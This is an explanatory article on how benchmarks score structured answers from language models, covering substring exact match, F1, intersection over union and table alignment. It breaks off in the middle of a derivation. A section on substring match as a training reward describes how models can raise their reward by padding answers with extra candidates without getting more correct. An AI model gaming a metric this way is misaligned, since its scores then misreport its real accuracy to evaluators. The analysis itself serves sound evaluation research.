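# How benchmarks score structured answers from language models: substring exact match, intersection over union, NDCG and pairwise accuracy

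## How a structured answer becomes a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of marking the results. Some benchmarks require free prose, which a person or another language model must judge. Others require structured answers, such as a name, a number, a ranking or a table, which a short program can check. The program applies a metric, which is a formula for comparing the model's answer with the reference answer, the one treated as correct. The result is a number, usually between 0 and 1.

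With structured answers, the same answer gets the same score every time, and scoring costs almost nothing. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 373 web-search questions, gives every answer a structured form for this reason. Six of the seven earlier search benchmarks it is compared with in the paper use a language model as judge.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the formula, and that choice determines what counts as a right answer. Four formulas matter most here. Substring exact match (SubEM) gives full marks if the reference appears anywhere in the model's output. Intersection over union (IoU) divides what the answer and reference share by everything found in either. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) adds up the value of the items in a ranking, giving more weight to early positions. Pairwise accuracy is the share of item pairs that are in the right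 order. The program needs an answer before it can apply any of these formulas.

### Getting the answer out of the output

A scoring program has to find the answer within the text a language model produces, so the prompt must tell the model what form the answer should take. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,500 questions about long documents in English and Chinese, uses a rigid template. Each prompt states the task, instructs the model to print "Answer" in square brackets and then one element per line, and ends with a sample output that has the right format but the wrong content. A second version of each prompt lets the model reason at length before printing the marker and the answer. In both versions, the program can find the marker and read the lines after it.

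*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), another benchmark for long inputs, puts two worked examples in most of its prompts. On a task that asks for a ranking of text passages, with inputs of about 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 24.8 to 31.4 out of 100. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was not trained to follow instructions, rose from 0.1 to 7.5. The examples presumably teach something about the task as well as the format, so not all of the gain comes from better formatting. But on a task that involves looking up values in a long dictionary, the examples lowered the score of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from 99.3 to 36.7.

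The program then extracts the answer from the surrounding text. If extraction fails, the score is usually zero. *Thinking in Structures* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning in which models put options in order, gives an invalid output 0 on both its strict and its lenient metric, even if the model worked out the right order before garbling the list.

Extraction can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's answer, such as a limit on response length. Chen and colleagues found that 538 of MiniMax-M2's 4,500 responses ran far past the study's default limit of 8,000 output tokens. That limit would have cut off many of those responses before any answer appeared, so the researchers raised it to 32,000.

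The program then normalises the extracted answer and the reference, cleaning up both so that trivial differences don't count. The *exact match* script on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and evaluation code, lowercases the text, deletes punctuation, deletes the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses extra spaces. "The Monsoon Trough." and "monsoon trough" both become "monsoon trough".

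These steps suit names better than numbers. Deleting punctuation turns "-2.2%", "2.2" and "22" into the same string, "22". The script also removes articles, so it deletes the multiple-choice answer "A". These flaws don't make the script bad at its original task, but the cleaning rules are part of the metric, and two benchmarks that both report "exact match" may use different rules.

The cleaning rules have to cover more for tables. *A-MapReduce* (2026), a paper about agents that fill in large tables from web searches, also puts numbers into the same format before comparing anything. In *SGR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, human reviewers define the cleaning rules.

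### Comparing it with the reference

What "the same as the reference" means depends on the shape of the answer. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four shapes:

- An item is a single string, such as a name or a date.
- A set is several items in no particular order.
- A list is several items whose order matters.
- A table has rows and named columns. One of their questions asks for every South Korean president and whether each declared martial law.

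List and table questions need more careful wording. If a question asks for a list without giving the sort order, several answers are correct, but the program has only one of them to compare against. Zhu and colleagues therefore require every list question to state its sorting rule. Every table question must give the exact column names, a column to sort by, and further columns to break ties.

The simplest comparison, exact match (EM), works for all four shapes. It is 1 if the whole answer equals the reference after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. A list must have every item in its place, and a table must have every cell right, which is hard when the average table answer in GISA has about 46 items. The best model Zhu and colleagues tested got 19.30% of the questions exactly right.

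Exact match can be harsh on short answers too. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, has at least three human answers to each question in its development and test sets. It scored the second human answer to each question against the others, as if a model had written it. These answers got 77.0% on exact match. Most of the misses came from inessential words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough".

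To give such an answer some credit, a metric has to break it into elements and count how many match. Write $A$ for the elements of the answer and $R$ for those of the reference. Precision is the share of the answer that is correct, and recall is the share of the reference that the answer found:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|A|}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|R|}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

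$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,|A\cap R|}{|A|+|R|}$$

The harmonic mean is there to stop a model from buying one with the other. Suppose a question has five right answers and a model lists a hundred candidates, the five among them. Recall is 1 and precision is 0.05. The ordinary average would be a respectable 0.525, while F1 is just under 0.1. (If nothing matches at all, the first form of the formula divides zero by zero, so implementations need a rule for that case. *A-MapReduce* adds a tiny constant to the denominator.)

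In *SQuAD* the elements are words, with articles and punctuation removed. If the answer is "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", both words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. The reference has four words without "the", and the answer contains two of them, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is two thirds. Exact match would score this answer 0. If a question has several references, the program scores the answer against each and keeps the highest score. Human answers scored 86.8% on F1, nearly ten points above their exact-match score.

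A set's elements are its items, but a table's elements can be either rows or cells. Row-level F1 counts a row as a match only if every cell in it is correct, while item-level F1 counts each cell separately. If a table of two rows and three columns has one wrong cell, row-level F1 is 0.5 and item-level F1 is 0.83.

To count cells, the program also has to know which rows to compare. If a model leaves out the first president and the program compares rows in order, every later row will look wrong. *SGR-Bench* avoids this with row keys, the column or columns that identify a row. The program pairs rows with the same key before comparing their cells.

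None of these counts depends on order. Shuffling a correct list leaves its F1 unchanged but drops its exact match to 0. Neither score is much use for telling a nearly right ranking from a very wrong one, which is why benchmarks also use NDCG and pairwise accuracy. *TopBench* (2026), a benchmark of prediction questions about tables, reports precision, recall and F1 when a question asks which candidates meet some conditions. When a question asks for, say, the ten candidates at highest risk, it uses NDCG and Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that is closely related to pairwise accuracy.

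### From one question to a benchmark score

A benchmark's overall score is normally the average of its question scores, often multiplied by 100. Chen and colleagues also run every model three times and average over the runs.

A plain average gives every question the same weight, so a single name counts as much as a table with dozens of cells. The mix of questions therefore strongly affects what the average measures. In GISA, 253 of the 373 questions ask for a table and 22 ask for a single item, so table questions account for about two thirds of the weight in a plain average.

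The reference answers also contain errors. When Chen and colleagues audited 300 of their questions, 97.3% of the reference answers were fully correct. They estimate that the faulty ones change the overall score by less than one point, which is small but about the size of the gap between their top two models.

### Which metric for which task

HELMET (Yen et al.) covers 21 datasets and uses SubEM for eight of them. Four are question-answering sets in which the model has to find a short answer in retrieved passages. The other four are synthetic recall tasks in which the model has to find a number or a code planted in a long text. In both cases the right answer is a short string, and the model's wording around it doesn't matter much.

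Passage re-ranking is scored with NDCG@10, which is NDCG over the first ten positions. The model receives a search query and a shuffled collection of passages, and it outputs the identifiers of the ten best passages in order. Human annotators have labelled each passage perfect, highly relevant or not relevant. The list stops at ten partly because longer lists take more computation to generate. The remaining datasets use other measures, including accuracy for classification and a language model as judge for summaries.

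LongBench Pro spreads its questions over more metrics. It has 25 types of task with 60 questions each, which gives the following division:

| Metric | What the questions ask for | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Supporting passages, members of a category, contradictions, rule violations, misspellings, changes between versions | 480 |
| SubEM | Calculated figures, category proportions, the state of something after many steps, the result of applying a rule | 360 |
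| Accuracy | A multiple-choice letter | 240 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Shuffled parts of a text in their original order, words sorted by frequency | 180 |
| NDCG@k | Items that meet a condition, in a stated order | 120 |
| Similarity to reference summaries | A summary | 120 |

Chen and colleagues briefly explain two of these choices. They use F1 for answers with several components that come from the source text, because it penalises spurious components. They use SubEM when there is a single correct answer that the model can't copy directly from the source. IoU isn't among their metrics, although it would fit many of the F1 tasks.

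Answers of the same shape can be scored with different metrics. Listing all the misspelt words in a document and listing all the invoices whose amounts fail to add up both produce a set, but the first task is scored with F1 and the second with SubEM. Two wrong extras at the end of the answer therefore lower the score on the first task but not on the second.

The ordering tasks divide in a similar way. Sorting five given words by frequency is scored with pairwise accuracy, while finding all reviews with at least 50 votes and sorting them by votes is scored with NDCG. Both answers are lists sorted by a number. The metrics probably differ because the first task gives the model the items to sort, while in the second the model also has to find them, and can miss some or add some that don't belong.

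### One question and three answers

To compare the metrics on equal terms, suppose a question asks for the five most relevant items in a collection, ordered from most to least relevant. The reference answer is P, Q, R, S, T.

NDCG also needs a gain for each item, which measures how relevant the item is. Here the gains are 5 for P, 4 for Q, 3 for R, 2 for S and 1 for T, and 0 for any other item.

Three models reply:

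- The short answer is "P, Q".
- The swapped answer is "Q, P, R, S, T".
- The padded answer is "P, Q, R, S, T" followed by five wrong items.

Which answer is best depends on what the reader needs. The short answer lists correct items in the right order and is enough for someone who wants only the top two, but it omits more than half of what the question asked for. The swapped answer has all five items and nothing else, but it puts the wrong one first, which would mislead anyone who acts on the first item alone. The padded answer starts with a perfect list, but a reader who doesn't already know the reference can't tell where that list ends.

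Each is defensible, depending on what the answer is for. The metrics also disagree about first, second and third place.

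## Substring exact match: credit any output that contains the answer

Chat models tend to answer in sentences. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model may reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" when the reference answer is just "Canberra". Exact match gives this reply 0, and F1 gives it a third, even though it contains the right answer. People who use SubEM think both scores mostly measure style here, and that a question about capitals shouldn't also test brevity. SubEM therefore checks only whether the output contains the reference answer.

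Style can greatly affect scores. *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for long inputs, tested Anthropic's Claude-100k on 104 questions taken from Google searches. The model's F1 was 9.84 out of 100. Its answers were on average 135 words longer than the references, and a perfect four-word answer surrounded by 135 other words can't score above 6. When the researchers told the model how long each reference was, its F1 rose to 57.76.

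The answers themselves hadn't improved. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the long answers a win rate of 56% against GPT-3.5 and the short ones 51%. Answer length also changed how the models ranked. Without the hint, ChatGLM2-32k, a small open model whose answers were only three words too long, beat Claude-100k by 31.45 to 9.84. With the hint, Claude-100k led by 57.76 to 37.94.

An and colleagues recommended length hints and language-model judges. SubEM removes the same penalty with almost no extra work and without telling the model anything about the reference. The penalty persisted beyond the models of 2023. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) compared exact match and F1 with a language-model judge on four question-answering datasets and found that both metrics underestimate what models can do. Human judgments supported the judge's higher scores.

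### Where the rule fits best

SubEM came to long-input benchmarks from question answering over retrieved passages. Yen and colleagues credit the rule to 2024 work by Asai and colleagues. For most of their question sets, they put the passage with the answer at six evenly spaced positions in the input, following *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 study of how models use long inputs.

Their tasks suit the rule well because they fill the rest of the input with related passages that don't contain the answer, so a model that copies a phrase from the wrong passage gets no credit. In one of the synthetic recall tasks, the model has to find a UUID, an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. If a short output contains the correct UUID, the model almost certainly found it in the input rather than producing it by chance. SubEM is most reliable in cases like this and becomes less reliable as the reference gets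 shorter or more common, or as the output gets longer.

### The algorithm

After extraction and normalisation, the basic version has two steps:

1. Check that neither the output nor the reference is now empty.
2. Give 1 if the reference occurs in the output as an unbroken run of characters, and 0 otherwise.

If $o$ is the output, $y$ the reference and $n$ the normalisation, then

$$\text{SubEM}(o,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n(y) \text{ occurs in } n(o)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

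The first step matters because an empty string counts as part of every string. Without this check, every output would score 1 on a multiple-choice question whose reference "A" had been deleted as an article during normalisation.

The second step requires the whole answer to appear in the output as one unbroken string. If the answer is "monsoon trough", the output "The movement of the monsoon trough" scores 1, but "A trough linked to the monsoon" scores 0 because it contains both words without containing the phrase.

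### Different rules with the same name

Many questions have several accepted answers, or aliases, such as "United States" and "US". The output is compared with each alias, and the best score counts, as with F1. Adding aliases can only raise scores, and short aliases can match by accident. The letters "us" occur in "Russia", so an output naming the wrong country would get full marks.

Other questions require the model to report several values. For their synthetic recall tasks, Yen and colleagues measure the fraction of reference values that occur in the output. If the input contains four numbers to find and the model reports three, it scores 0.75. Under the alias rule it would score 1, because one match is enough. Yen and colleagues call both rules SubEM in the same paper, but they are equivalent only when there is a single value to find.

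A third version gives a score of 1 if the reference occurs in the answer or the answer occurs in the reference. Song, Jing and colleagues (2026) use it to score *MemDuet*, a system in which a small model picks out parts of a long document and a larger one keeps notes on them. They take the rule from the scoring program of MemAgent, an earlier system of the same type. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a paper on training similar systems, also uses a two-way rule.

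Checking both ways helps when the answer is shorter than the reference. "Monsoon trough" scores 0 against "movement of the monsoon trough" under the basic rule and 1 under the two-way rule, which seems fair. But "movement" and "of" also score 1, because the rule doesn't require the answer to contain the important part of the reference. The version in *Learning to Remember* doesn't even require the match to consist of whole words.

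These choices can matter when results are close. On inputs of 3.5 million tokens, Song and colleagues report 75.78% for their system and 71.88% for MemAgent, a difference of five questions on a 128-question test. They score both systems by the same rule, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but neither figure can be compared with a one-way SubEM score from another paper.

The shared example shows that the rules can score the same answer very differently. The reference is P, Q, R, S, T. The short answer is "P, Q", the swapped answer puts Q before P, and the padded answer adds five wrong items to the correct list.

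| Rule | Short | Swapped | Padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reference occurs in the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of reference items that occur in the answer | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Either one occurs in the other | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The padded answer gets full marks because no version of SubEM penalizes extra material. The short answer gets 0, 0.4 or 1, depending on the version. The swapped answer fails if the program treats the list as one string, but passes if it checks for each item separately, because order then doesn't matter.

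The letters in this example stand for longer names. If the items were actually single letters, a program that looks for them one by one would score the output "Answer: P, Q" at 0.8, because it would also find "r" and "s" in the word "Answer" and count four of the five items.

Unordered lists have the same ambiguity. In LongBench Pro's task of listing faulty invoices, for example, suppose the reference has three invoice numbers on three lines, and a model finds all three but prints them in a different order. A program that joins the lines before comparing gives 0, while one that looks for each line gives 1. If the model finds only two, a line-by-line program gives two thirds if it averages the lines, or 0 if it requires all of them. Readers can't tell which method was used from the label "SubEM" in a results table.

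### Wrong answers that pass and right answers that fail

*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 789 questions about long conversations with images, defines SubEM but rejects string matching as its main metric. The answers include counts, dates, sums of money, A-or-B choices, orderings and refusals, and the paper reports that models often add several sentences of explanation to a correct answer. These questions are good test cases for SubEM's failures.

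In one conversation, a user's favourite hat changes several times, and the question is which hat is the favourite now. The reference answer is "baseball cap". An output that lists every hat in the conversation contains "baseball cap" and scores 1, even though it doesn't identify the current favourite.

Listing candidates like this raises a model's expected score under SubEM. Suppose a model's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, and its next four guesses have chances of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Giving only the best guess scores 0.4 on average under both exact match and SubEM. Listing all five scores 0.9 on average under SubEM and zero under exact match. Under F1, if each candidate is a single word, a list of five that includes the right one scores a third, for an average of 0.3, so the model does better by giving only its best guess. Unless the benchmark limits output length, a model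 could even copy the whole input into its answer and get full marks under SubEM on every question whose answer appears there.

Negation is invisible to the rule. "It used to be a baseball cap, but it isn't any more" scores 1.

A short reference can appear by chance inside a wrong answer, which then gets credit. Another question asks how many educational board games a family has, and the answer is 4. The outputs "14" and "I found three, including the one you bought on 4 May" both contain "4". If the reference is "No", any output containing "know" or "cannot" matches. A reference of "$80" becomes "80" after normalisation, so it matches "$180".

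Requiring the match to start and end at a word boundary fixes the "$180" case, but the result still depends on how the program handles punctuation. If it replaces each mark with a space, "$1.80" becomes "1 80", and "80" counts as a separate word. If it deletes the marks, as in *Learning to Remember*, a reference answer of "$260.00" becomes "26000", and the correct output "$260" fails because it lacks the two extra zeros. The two-way rule would accept "260" here, but it would also accept "2".

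Correct paraphrases fail too. One reference answer for the shape of Mount Fuji in a print is "Triangular", so an output that calls it "a triangle" scores 0. So does "1 March 2019" when the reference is "2019/03/01". Aliases help when the alternatives can be listed in advance, which is easy for country names and hard for descriptions.

SubEM scores for refusals depend heavily on the reference string. Ren and colleagues removed the evidence for 90 of their questions, so the right response is to decline. The dataset stores the reference for these questions as "NOT_MENTIONED", but the reply specified in the prompt is "Insufficient information". A plain SubEM comparison with the stored string would give 0 to every model that followed the prompt. On the final runs, a rule that looked for the accepted refusal phrase instead agreed with human graders 95.9% of the time.

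Finally, the reference may occur only in the model's reasoning. A model might reject the baseball cap while reasoning and answer with a felt hat. If the program searches the whole output, that answer still earns full marks. Ren and colleagues call this SubEM's main fault, because it inflates the scores of wordy models. They allowed ordinary models 2,048 output tokens and reasoning models 16,384, which gives reasoning models much more room for accidental matches.

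A fairly good remedy for this last failure is to extract the final answer first and search only there, as Song and colleagues do. But a correct answer in the wrong place then scores 0, which brings back some of the strictness about form that SubEM was supposed to remove. Extraction also doesn't help when the final answer itself contains a list or a negation.

### How often the errors matter

SubEM can be too strict on balance, though people usually describe it as lenient. *RENDER* (2026), a study of how to evaluate memory systems for language models, scored the same answers with a substring rule, normalised exact match and a language-model judge. The substring rule and the judge agreed on 87.2% of 13,500 answers in one set of experiments and 87.9% of 18,000 in another. In one condition, with 4,500 answers from nine models, accuracy was 38.5% under the substring rule and 50.5% under the judge.

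A gap of 12 points is about as large as the overall rate of disagreement, which suggests that most disagreements in this condition were answers, such as paraphrases, that the judge accepted and the substring rule missed. Wrong answers that the rule credited because they contained the reference must have been much rarer, unless the judge accepted them too.

Normalised exact match scored 38.6% in the same condition, slightly more than the substring rule. The two scorers in *RENDER* must therefore clean the text differently, because with the same cleaning, any output that matched the answer exactly would also contain it. The close scores also mean that accepting answers inside longer outputs made almost no difference to the average here. Presumably most outputs were already short, with few words around the answer.

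A judge also makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues had three people grade 484 answers and agree on each verdict. Their judge, the large open model Qwen3-VL-235B, matched 93.6% of those verdicts. In 29 of its 31 errors, it accepted a wrong answer. If the judge in *RENDER* had a similar bias, that bias explains part of the 12-point gap.

Ren and colleagues also tried a stricter alternative to substring matching. For seven of their nine question types, they wrote a rule that fits the type, such as comparing counts as integers, sums of money as amounts, and dates after converting them to one format. These rules are as repeatable as SubEM and take as little compute, but they don't accept "14" when the answer is "4". On 12,234 answers, the rules and the judge agreed 93.6% of the time, which happens to be the same figure as for the human graders. The judge accepted 42.3% of the answers and the rules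 37.8%.

Agreement varied with the type of question. It was 98.5% for sums of money and 87.4% for ordering events. On the ordering questions, the judge accepted 27.5% of answers and the rule accepted 15.0%. The judge seems to have passed orderings that were nearly right.

Switching from the judge to the rules left the top five models the same, but three others dropped out of the top ten. All three wrote long justifications, which the judge credited and the rules rejected. The rules therefore fixed the problem with short numbers but brought back the penalty for wordiness that SubEM is meant to avoid.

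### SubEM as a training reward

Developers also use answer-matching formulas to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a program uses the formula to reward each attempt, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A weakness in the formula matters more here than in a benchmark, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward.

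There is a reasonable case for a lenient reward. One common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If there are $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If every attempt gets the same reward, the numerator is 0 for all of them and the model learns almost nothing from the question. This happens very often with a strict reward and a weak model, because every attempt scores 0.

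In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with five attempts per question. Before training, its answers matched the reference exactly 9.2% of the time and contained it 14.6% of the time. If every question were equally hard, all five attempts would fail on about 62% of questions under exact match and 45% under SubEM. Both figures are too low because real questions vary in difficulty, but SubEM would still give the model more to learn from.

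Using substring match as a training reward encourages padding, which exact match never rewards. A model can more than double its reward by listing five candidates, as in the example above, without learning anything about the subject. Song and colleagues test their system with the two-way substring rule, but in training they give a reward of 1 only if the answer inside a marked box near the end of the output exactly matches an accepted answer.

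Jayadas and colleagues provide only some indirect evidence on whether rewarding substring matches teaches a model to pad. They didn't use that reward either, but they scored their runs with exact match, F1 and substring match. They compared three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any answer in a valid format. They ran each reward with three different random seeds. The scores below are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks, and the last column divides exact match by substring match.

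| Training reward | Exact match | F1 | Substring match | Share of substring matches that are exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 | 63% |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 90% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 | 82% |
| F1 with a minimum | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 | 87% |

Before training, more than a third of the answers that contained the reference also contained other text. Training with the exact-match reward removed most of this extra text, while plain F1, which penalizes extra words less, removed less of it. Models seem to trim their answers about as much as the reward requires. SubEM doesn't penalize extra text, so models trained on it would probably leave some padding, but three runs per reward are thin evidence for a general rule.

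Models trained with the exact-match reward scored lowest in every column, including exact match, partly because they often failed to finish. On questions that require several steps, 22.8% of their attempts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for models trained with F1 and 5.0% for those trained with F1 with a minimum. All three metrics score only the final answer, so an unfinished attempt gets 0. A substring rule that searched the whole output might have credited some of these attempts for a name that appeared along the way.

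One of the lenient rewards also went up without a matching gain in correct answers. In the longest set of runs, F1 with a minimum reached the highest peak reward during training, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, 20.5%. Plain F1 reached a peak reward of 0.314 and a peak exact-match rate of 21.9%. The minimum gave credit to wrong answers in the right format. Jayadas and colleagues conclude that rewards of different shapes aren't comparable, and instead rank their models by exact match on separate test questions. The same precaution would apply to a model trained on SubEM, whose reward could rise simply because its answers got longer.

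## Intersection over union: credit the overlap between two tables

Intersection over union (IoU) scores the whole output, whereas SubEM rewards padding because it ignores everything outside the matched string. IoU treats a table as a collection of separate facts, such as "the capital of Peru is Lima", and gives credit for the facts that the answer shares with the reference. An invented fact counts against the answer as much as a missing one.

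If $A$ is the set of elements in the answer and $R$ the set in the reference, then

$$\text{IoU}(A,R)=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|A\cup R|}=\frac{s}{s+m+e}$$

where $s$ is the number of elements they share, $m$ the number missing from the answer and $e$ the number of extra ones. For a given $s$, each missing or extra element adds one to the denominator. A wrong value adds two, because the right value is missing and the wrong one is extra. Leaving a cell blank therefore costs less than filling it in wrongly, as long as the program doesn't count blanks as answers.

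In the running example, the reference is P, Q, R, S, T. The short answer "P, Q" shares two elements out of five and scores 0.4. The padded answer shares five out of ten and scores 0.5. The swapped answer scores 1, because sets have no order.

Guessing can still raise a model's expected IoU. If the model with the short answer adds a third item, its score rises to 3/5 if the guess is right and falls to 2/6 if it's wrong, so guessing helps on average if the chance of being right is above 25%. In general, with $s$ shared elements and $u$ elements in the union, one more guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds $s/(s+u+1)$. That threshold rises with the score but always stays below one half, so a weak model can gain by including guesses that are probably wrong. Under SubEM, a guess raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right.

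### From botany to tables

The botanist Paul Jaccard introduced this ratio around 1900 to compare the plant species of different Alpine areas, and researchers in many fields still call it the Jaccard index. Computer vision researchers later adopted it for object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in an image. They divide the area where the model's box and the reference box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection usually counts as correct if the result passes a threshold, often 0.5.

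*Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (Soric, Manolescu and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio on both images and text. It tests 15 systems that find tables in PDF pages and convert them to a structured format. A table counts as found if the IoU of the predicted and reference boxes is above 0.5. One system, GOT, outputs tables without coordinates, so the paperpaper instead splits the text of each table into 2-grams (overlapping two-part snippets) and measures the overlap between the two collections.

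The elements can be anything a program can count. With tables, the choice of element often matters more than the choice of formula.

### Rows, cells or regions

Suppose the reference is this table, with the country as the row key:

| Country | Capital | Currency |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | yen |
| Peru | Lima | sol |
| Kenya | Nairobi | shilling |

The table has three elements if the program counts rows and nine if it counts cells. Each cell needs a label with its row key and column, so that the element is "Peru, capital: Lima" rather than "Lima". Without these labels, a model could swap Lima and Nairobi and still score 1.

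One model gets every country and capital right and every currency wrong. Its table shares six cells with the reference, and the union has twelve because it also includes the three correct currencies and the three wrong ones. Its cell IoU is 6/12 = 0.5 and its row IoU is 0. A second model returns the first two rows correctly and omits the third, Kenya. Its cell IoU is 6/9 and its row IoU is 2/3, both about 0.67.

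Both versions give the second answer a higher score here, but they can rank answers differently. A third model that returns only the Japan row gets 0.33 on both, which is higher than the first model's row score but lower than its cell score.

The same thing happens with real systems. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests search agents on 200 questions that require large tables, using F1 for both rows and cells. Among single agents, OpenAI's o3 led on rows with 34.0% to Claude Sonnet 4's 31.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4 led on cells with 57.9% to o3's 52.6%. Claude found more of the individual facts, but its errors were presumably spread over more rows.

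Another reversal probably has a different cause. *DBRAG* (Ampofo, Kubo and Difallah, 2026) compares systems that answer database questions with a table. On GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, a specially trained model called MTQA scored 54.8% on row F1, while ReadTable, a baseline that pastes whole tables into a language model's prompt, scored 52.6%. On cell F1, ReadTable won by 66.0% to 54.8%. ReadTable's columns had a recall of 58.9% and a precision of 50.1%, which suggests that it often added columns that didn't belong. An extra column prevents every row from matching, but the correct cells still match.

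One reason to score by row is that a record with one wrong field can be useless, or worse than useless if the reader can't tell which field is wrong. But someone who plans to check the table anyway has less work to do if most of it is right, which favors scoring by cell.

Row scores also depend heavily on the width of the table. If every cell had an independent 90% chance of being right, a four-column row would be fully correct 66% of the time and an eleven-column row 31% of the time. In the benchmark from *Beyond Isolated Dots* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2025), models build tables from long documents. The academic tables average four columns and the medical tables about eleven. A strict row score would make the medical tables look much harder even if models were equally accurate on each cell.

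Cell scores have the opposite weakness, because they count easy cells as much as hard ones. If a question already names the three countries, a model can copy them, leave everything else blank and get a cell IoU of 3/9 = 0.33. In one question, Wong and colleagues ask for every Taylor Swift concert over 15 years. One of the five columns is the tour's name, which stays the same for dozens of rows at a time.

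The third kind of element is a cell in a grid. *Structured Prediction for Scalable Spreadsheet Table Understanding* (Gauquier, Manolescu and Senellart, 2026) tests systems that find where tables begin and end in a spreadsheet. Each answer is a rectangular range such as A1:C4, and its elements are the cells inside it, whatever they contain. The researchers pair predicted and reference ranges, starting with the pair that has the highest IoU, and report the share of predictions whose IoU passes each threshold from 0 to 1.

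Scoring at several thresholds shows errors that a single lenient threshold would hide. If a table has 100 rows of data under one header row, a range that misses only the header has an IoU of 100/101, or about 0.99, even though it omits every column name. Mondrian, a system that looks for dense regions in a sheet, did about as well as several competitors at low thresholds. At a threshold of 1, which requires an exact match, only 42.3% of its predictions passed, compared with 81.5% for the researchers' own system.

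### Lining up the rows and columns

The strictest way to pair rows is to require identical row keys. *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues, 2024) does this in a benchmark of 100 Wikipedia tables that models must reproduce from memory. If a table has two key columns, such as year and competition, both must match.

If a row's key is wrong, the model then gets no credit for any cell in that row. If a model writes "Kenia" in the country table, the program finds no match for that row, so three cells are missing and three are extra. Cell IoU falls to 6/12 = 0.5, the same as for getting all three currencies wrong. This is reasonable if the key names the wrong country, because the other facts in the row are then attached to the wrong country, but it's unreasonable if the key is only a spelling variant.

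Wong and colleagues therefore use a language model to match the names in the key columns before joining the two tables. The join is mechanical, but the score depends on that model's decisions about which names mean the same thing.

Berkovitch and colleagues also tested how much the keys matter. When GPT-4 wrote one row at a time, the average F1 over all cells was 19.6%, and it rose to 40.0% when they supplied the correct keys. Some of that gain is automatic, because the supplied keys count as correct cells. But F1 on the other cells also nearly doubled, from 12.2% to 23.9%, so many of the model's errors were about which rows the table should have.

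Columns need aligning too. Zhong and colleagues normally tell models which columns to produce, but on the medical tables they also tried letting models choose. Supplying the column names raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's cell F1 from 19.6% to 28.4%. Better alignment can't explain all of the gain, because the share of outputs that could be parsed as tables also rose, from 64.9% to 95.9%. A model that chooses different but sensible columns can lose many points under a cell metric without stating anything false.

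### Duplicates and near matches

A set contains each element only once. If a model lists Peru twice and gets everything else right, the duplicate disappears when the program turns the rows into a set, and the row IoU is 1. To penalize the duplicate, the program needs a multiset, which also records how many times each element occurs. Soric and colleagues give the usual rule, in which the intersection keeps the smaller of each element's two counts and the union keeps the larger. The answer with two Peru rows then scores 3/4.

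Multisets also matter for unlabelled cells, because values such as "yes" or "United States" can occur in many rows. Wong and colleagues define their cell score over multisets. Berkovitch and colleagues say their program handles duplicates but don't give the rule, so someone reimplementing the metric would have to guess.

The program also needs a rule for when two cells are equal. Besides cleaning the text, Berkovitch and colleagues convert dates to one format, treat "none", "n/a" and an empty cell as the same, and allow numbers to differ by 0.1%. A percentage tolerance works better for revenues than for years. Since 0.1% of 2000 is 2, the program would accept 1999 as a match for 2000 unless it treated both as dates.

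Wong and colleagues choose a matching rule for each column. In the concert question, the date and the tour name must match exactly, while a language model decides whether two venue names refer to the same place. Other questions use approximate matching for numbers or a special comparison for web links.

Zhong and colleagues go further and allow a cell to match partly. GPT-4o gives each pair of aligned cells a score between 0 and 1, so a cell that lists three drugs can earn something for two of them. If $S$ is the sum of these scores and $N_A$ and $N_R$ are the numbers of cells in the answer and the reference, then

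$$F_1=\frac{2S}{N_A+N_R}\qquad\text{and the matching IoU would be}\qquad \frac{S}{N_A+N_R-S}$$

With scores of only 0 and 1, these are the ordinary formulas.

### How IoU relates to F1

Most of these benchmarks report F1 rather than IoU. On any single answer, the choice makes no difference to which answer is better. Let $s$ be the number of shared elements and $t=|A|+|R|$. The union has $t-s$ elements, because adding the two sizes counts the shared elements twice. So

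$$F_1=\frac{2s}{t},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{s}{t-s}$$

The first equation gives $s=F_1t/2$. Putting this into the second, and cancelling $t$, gives

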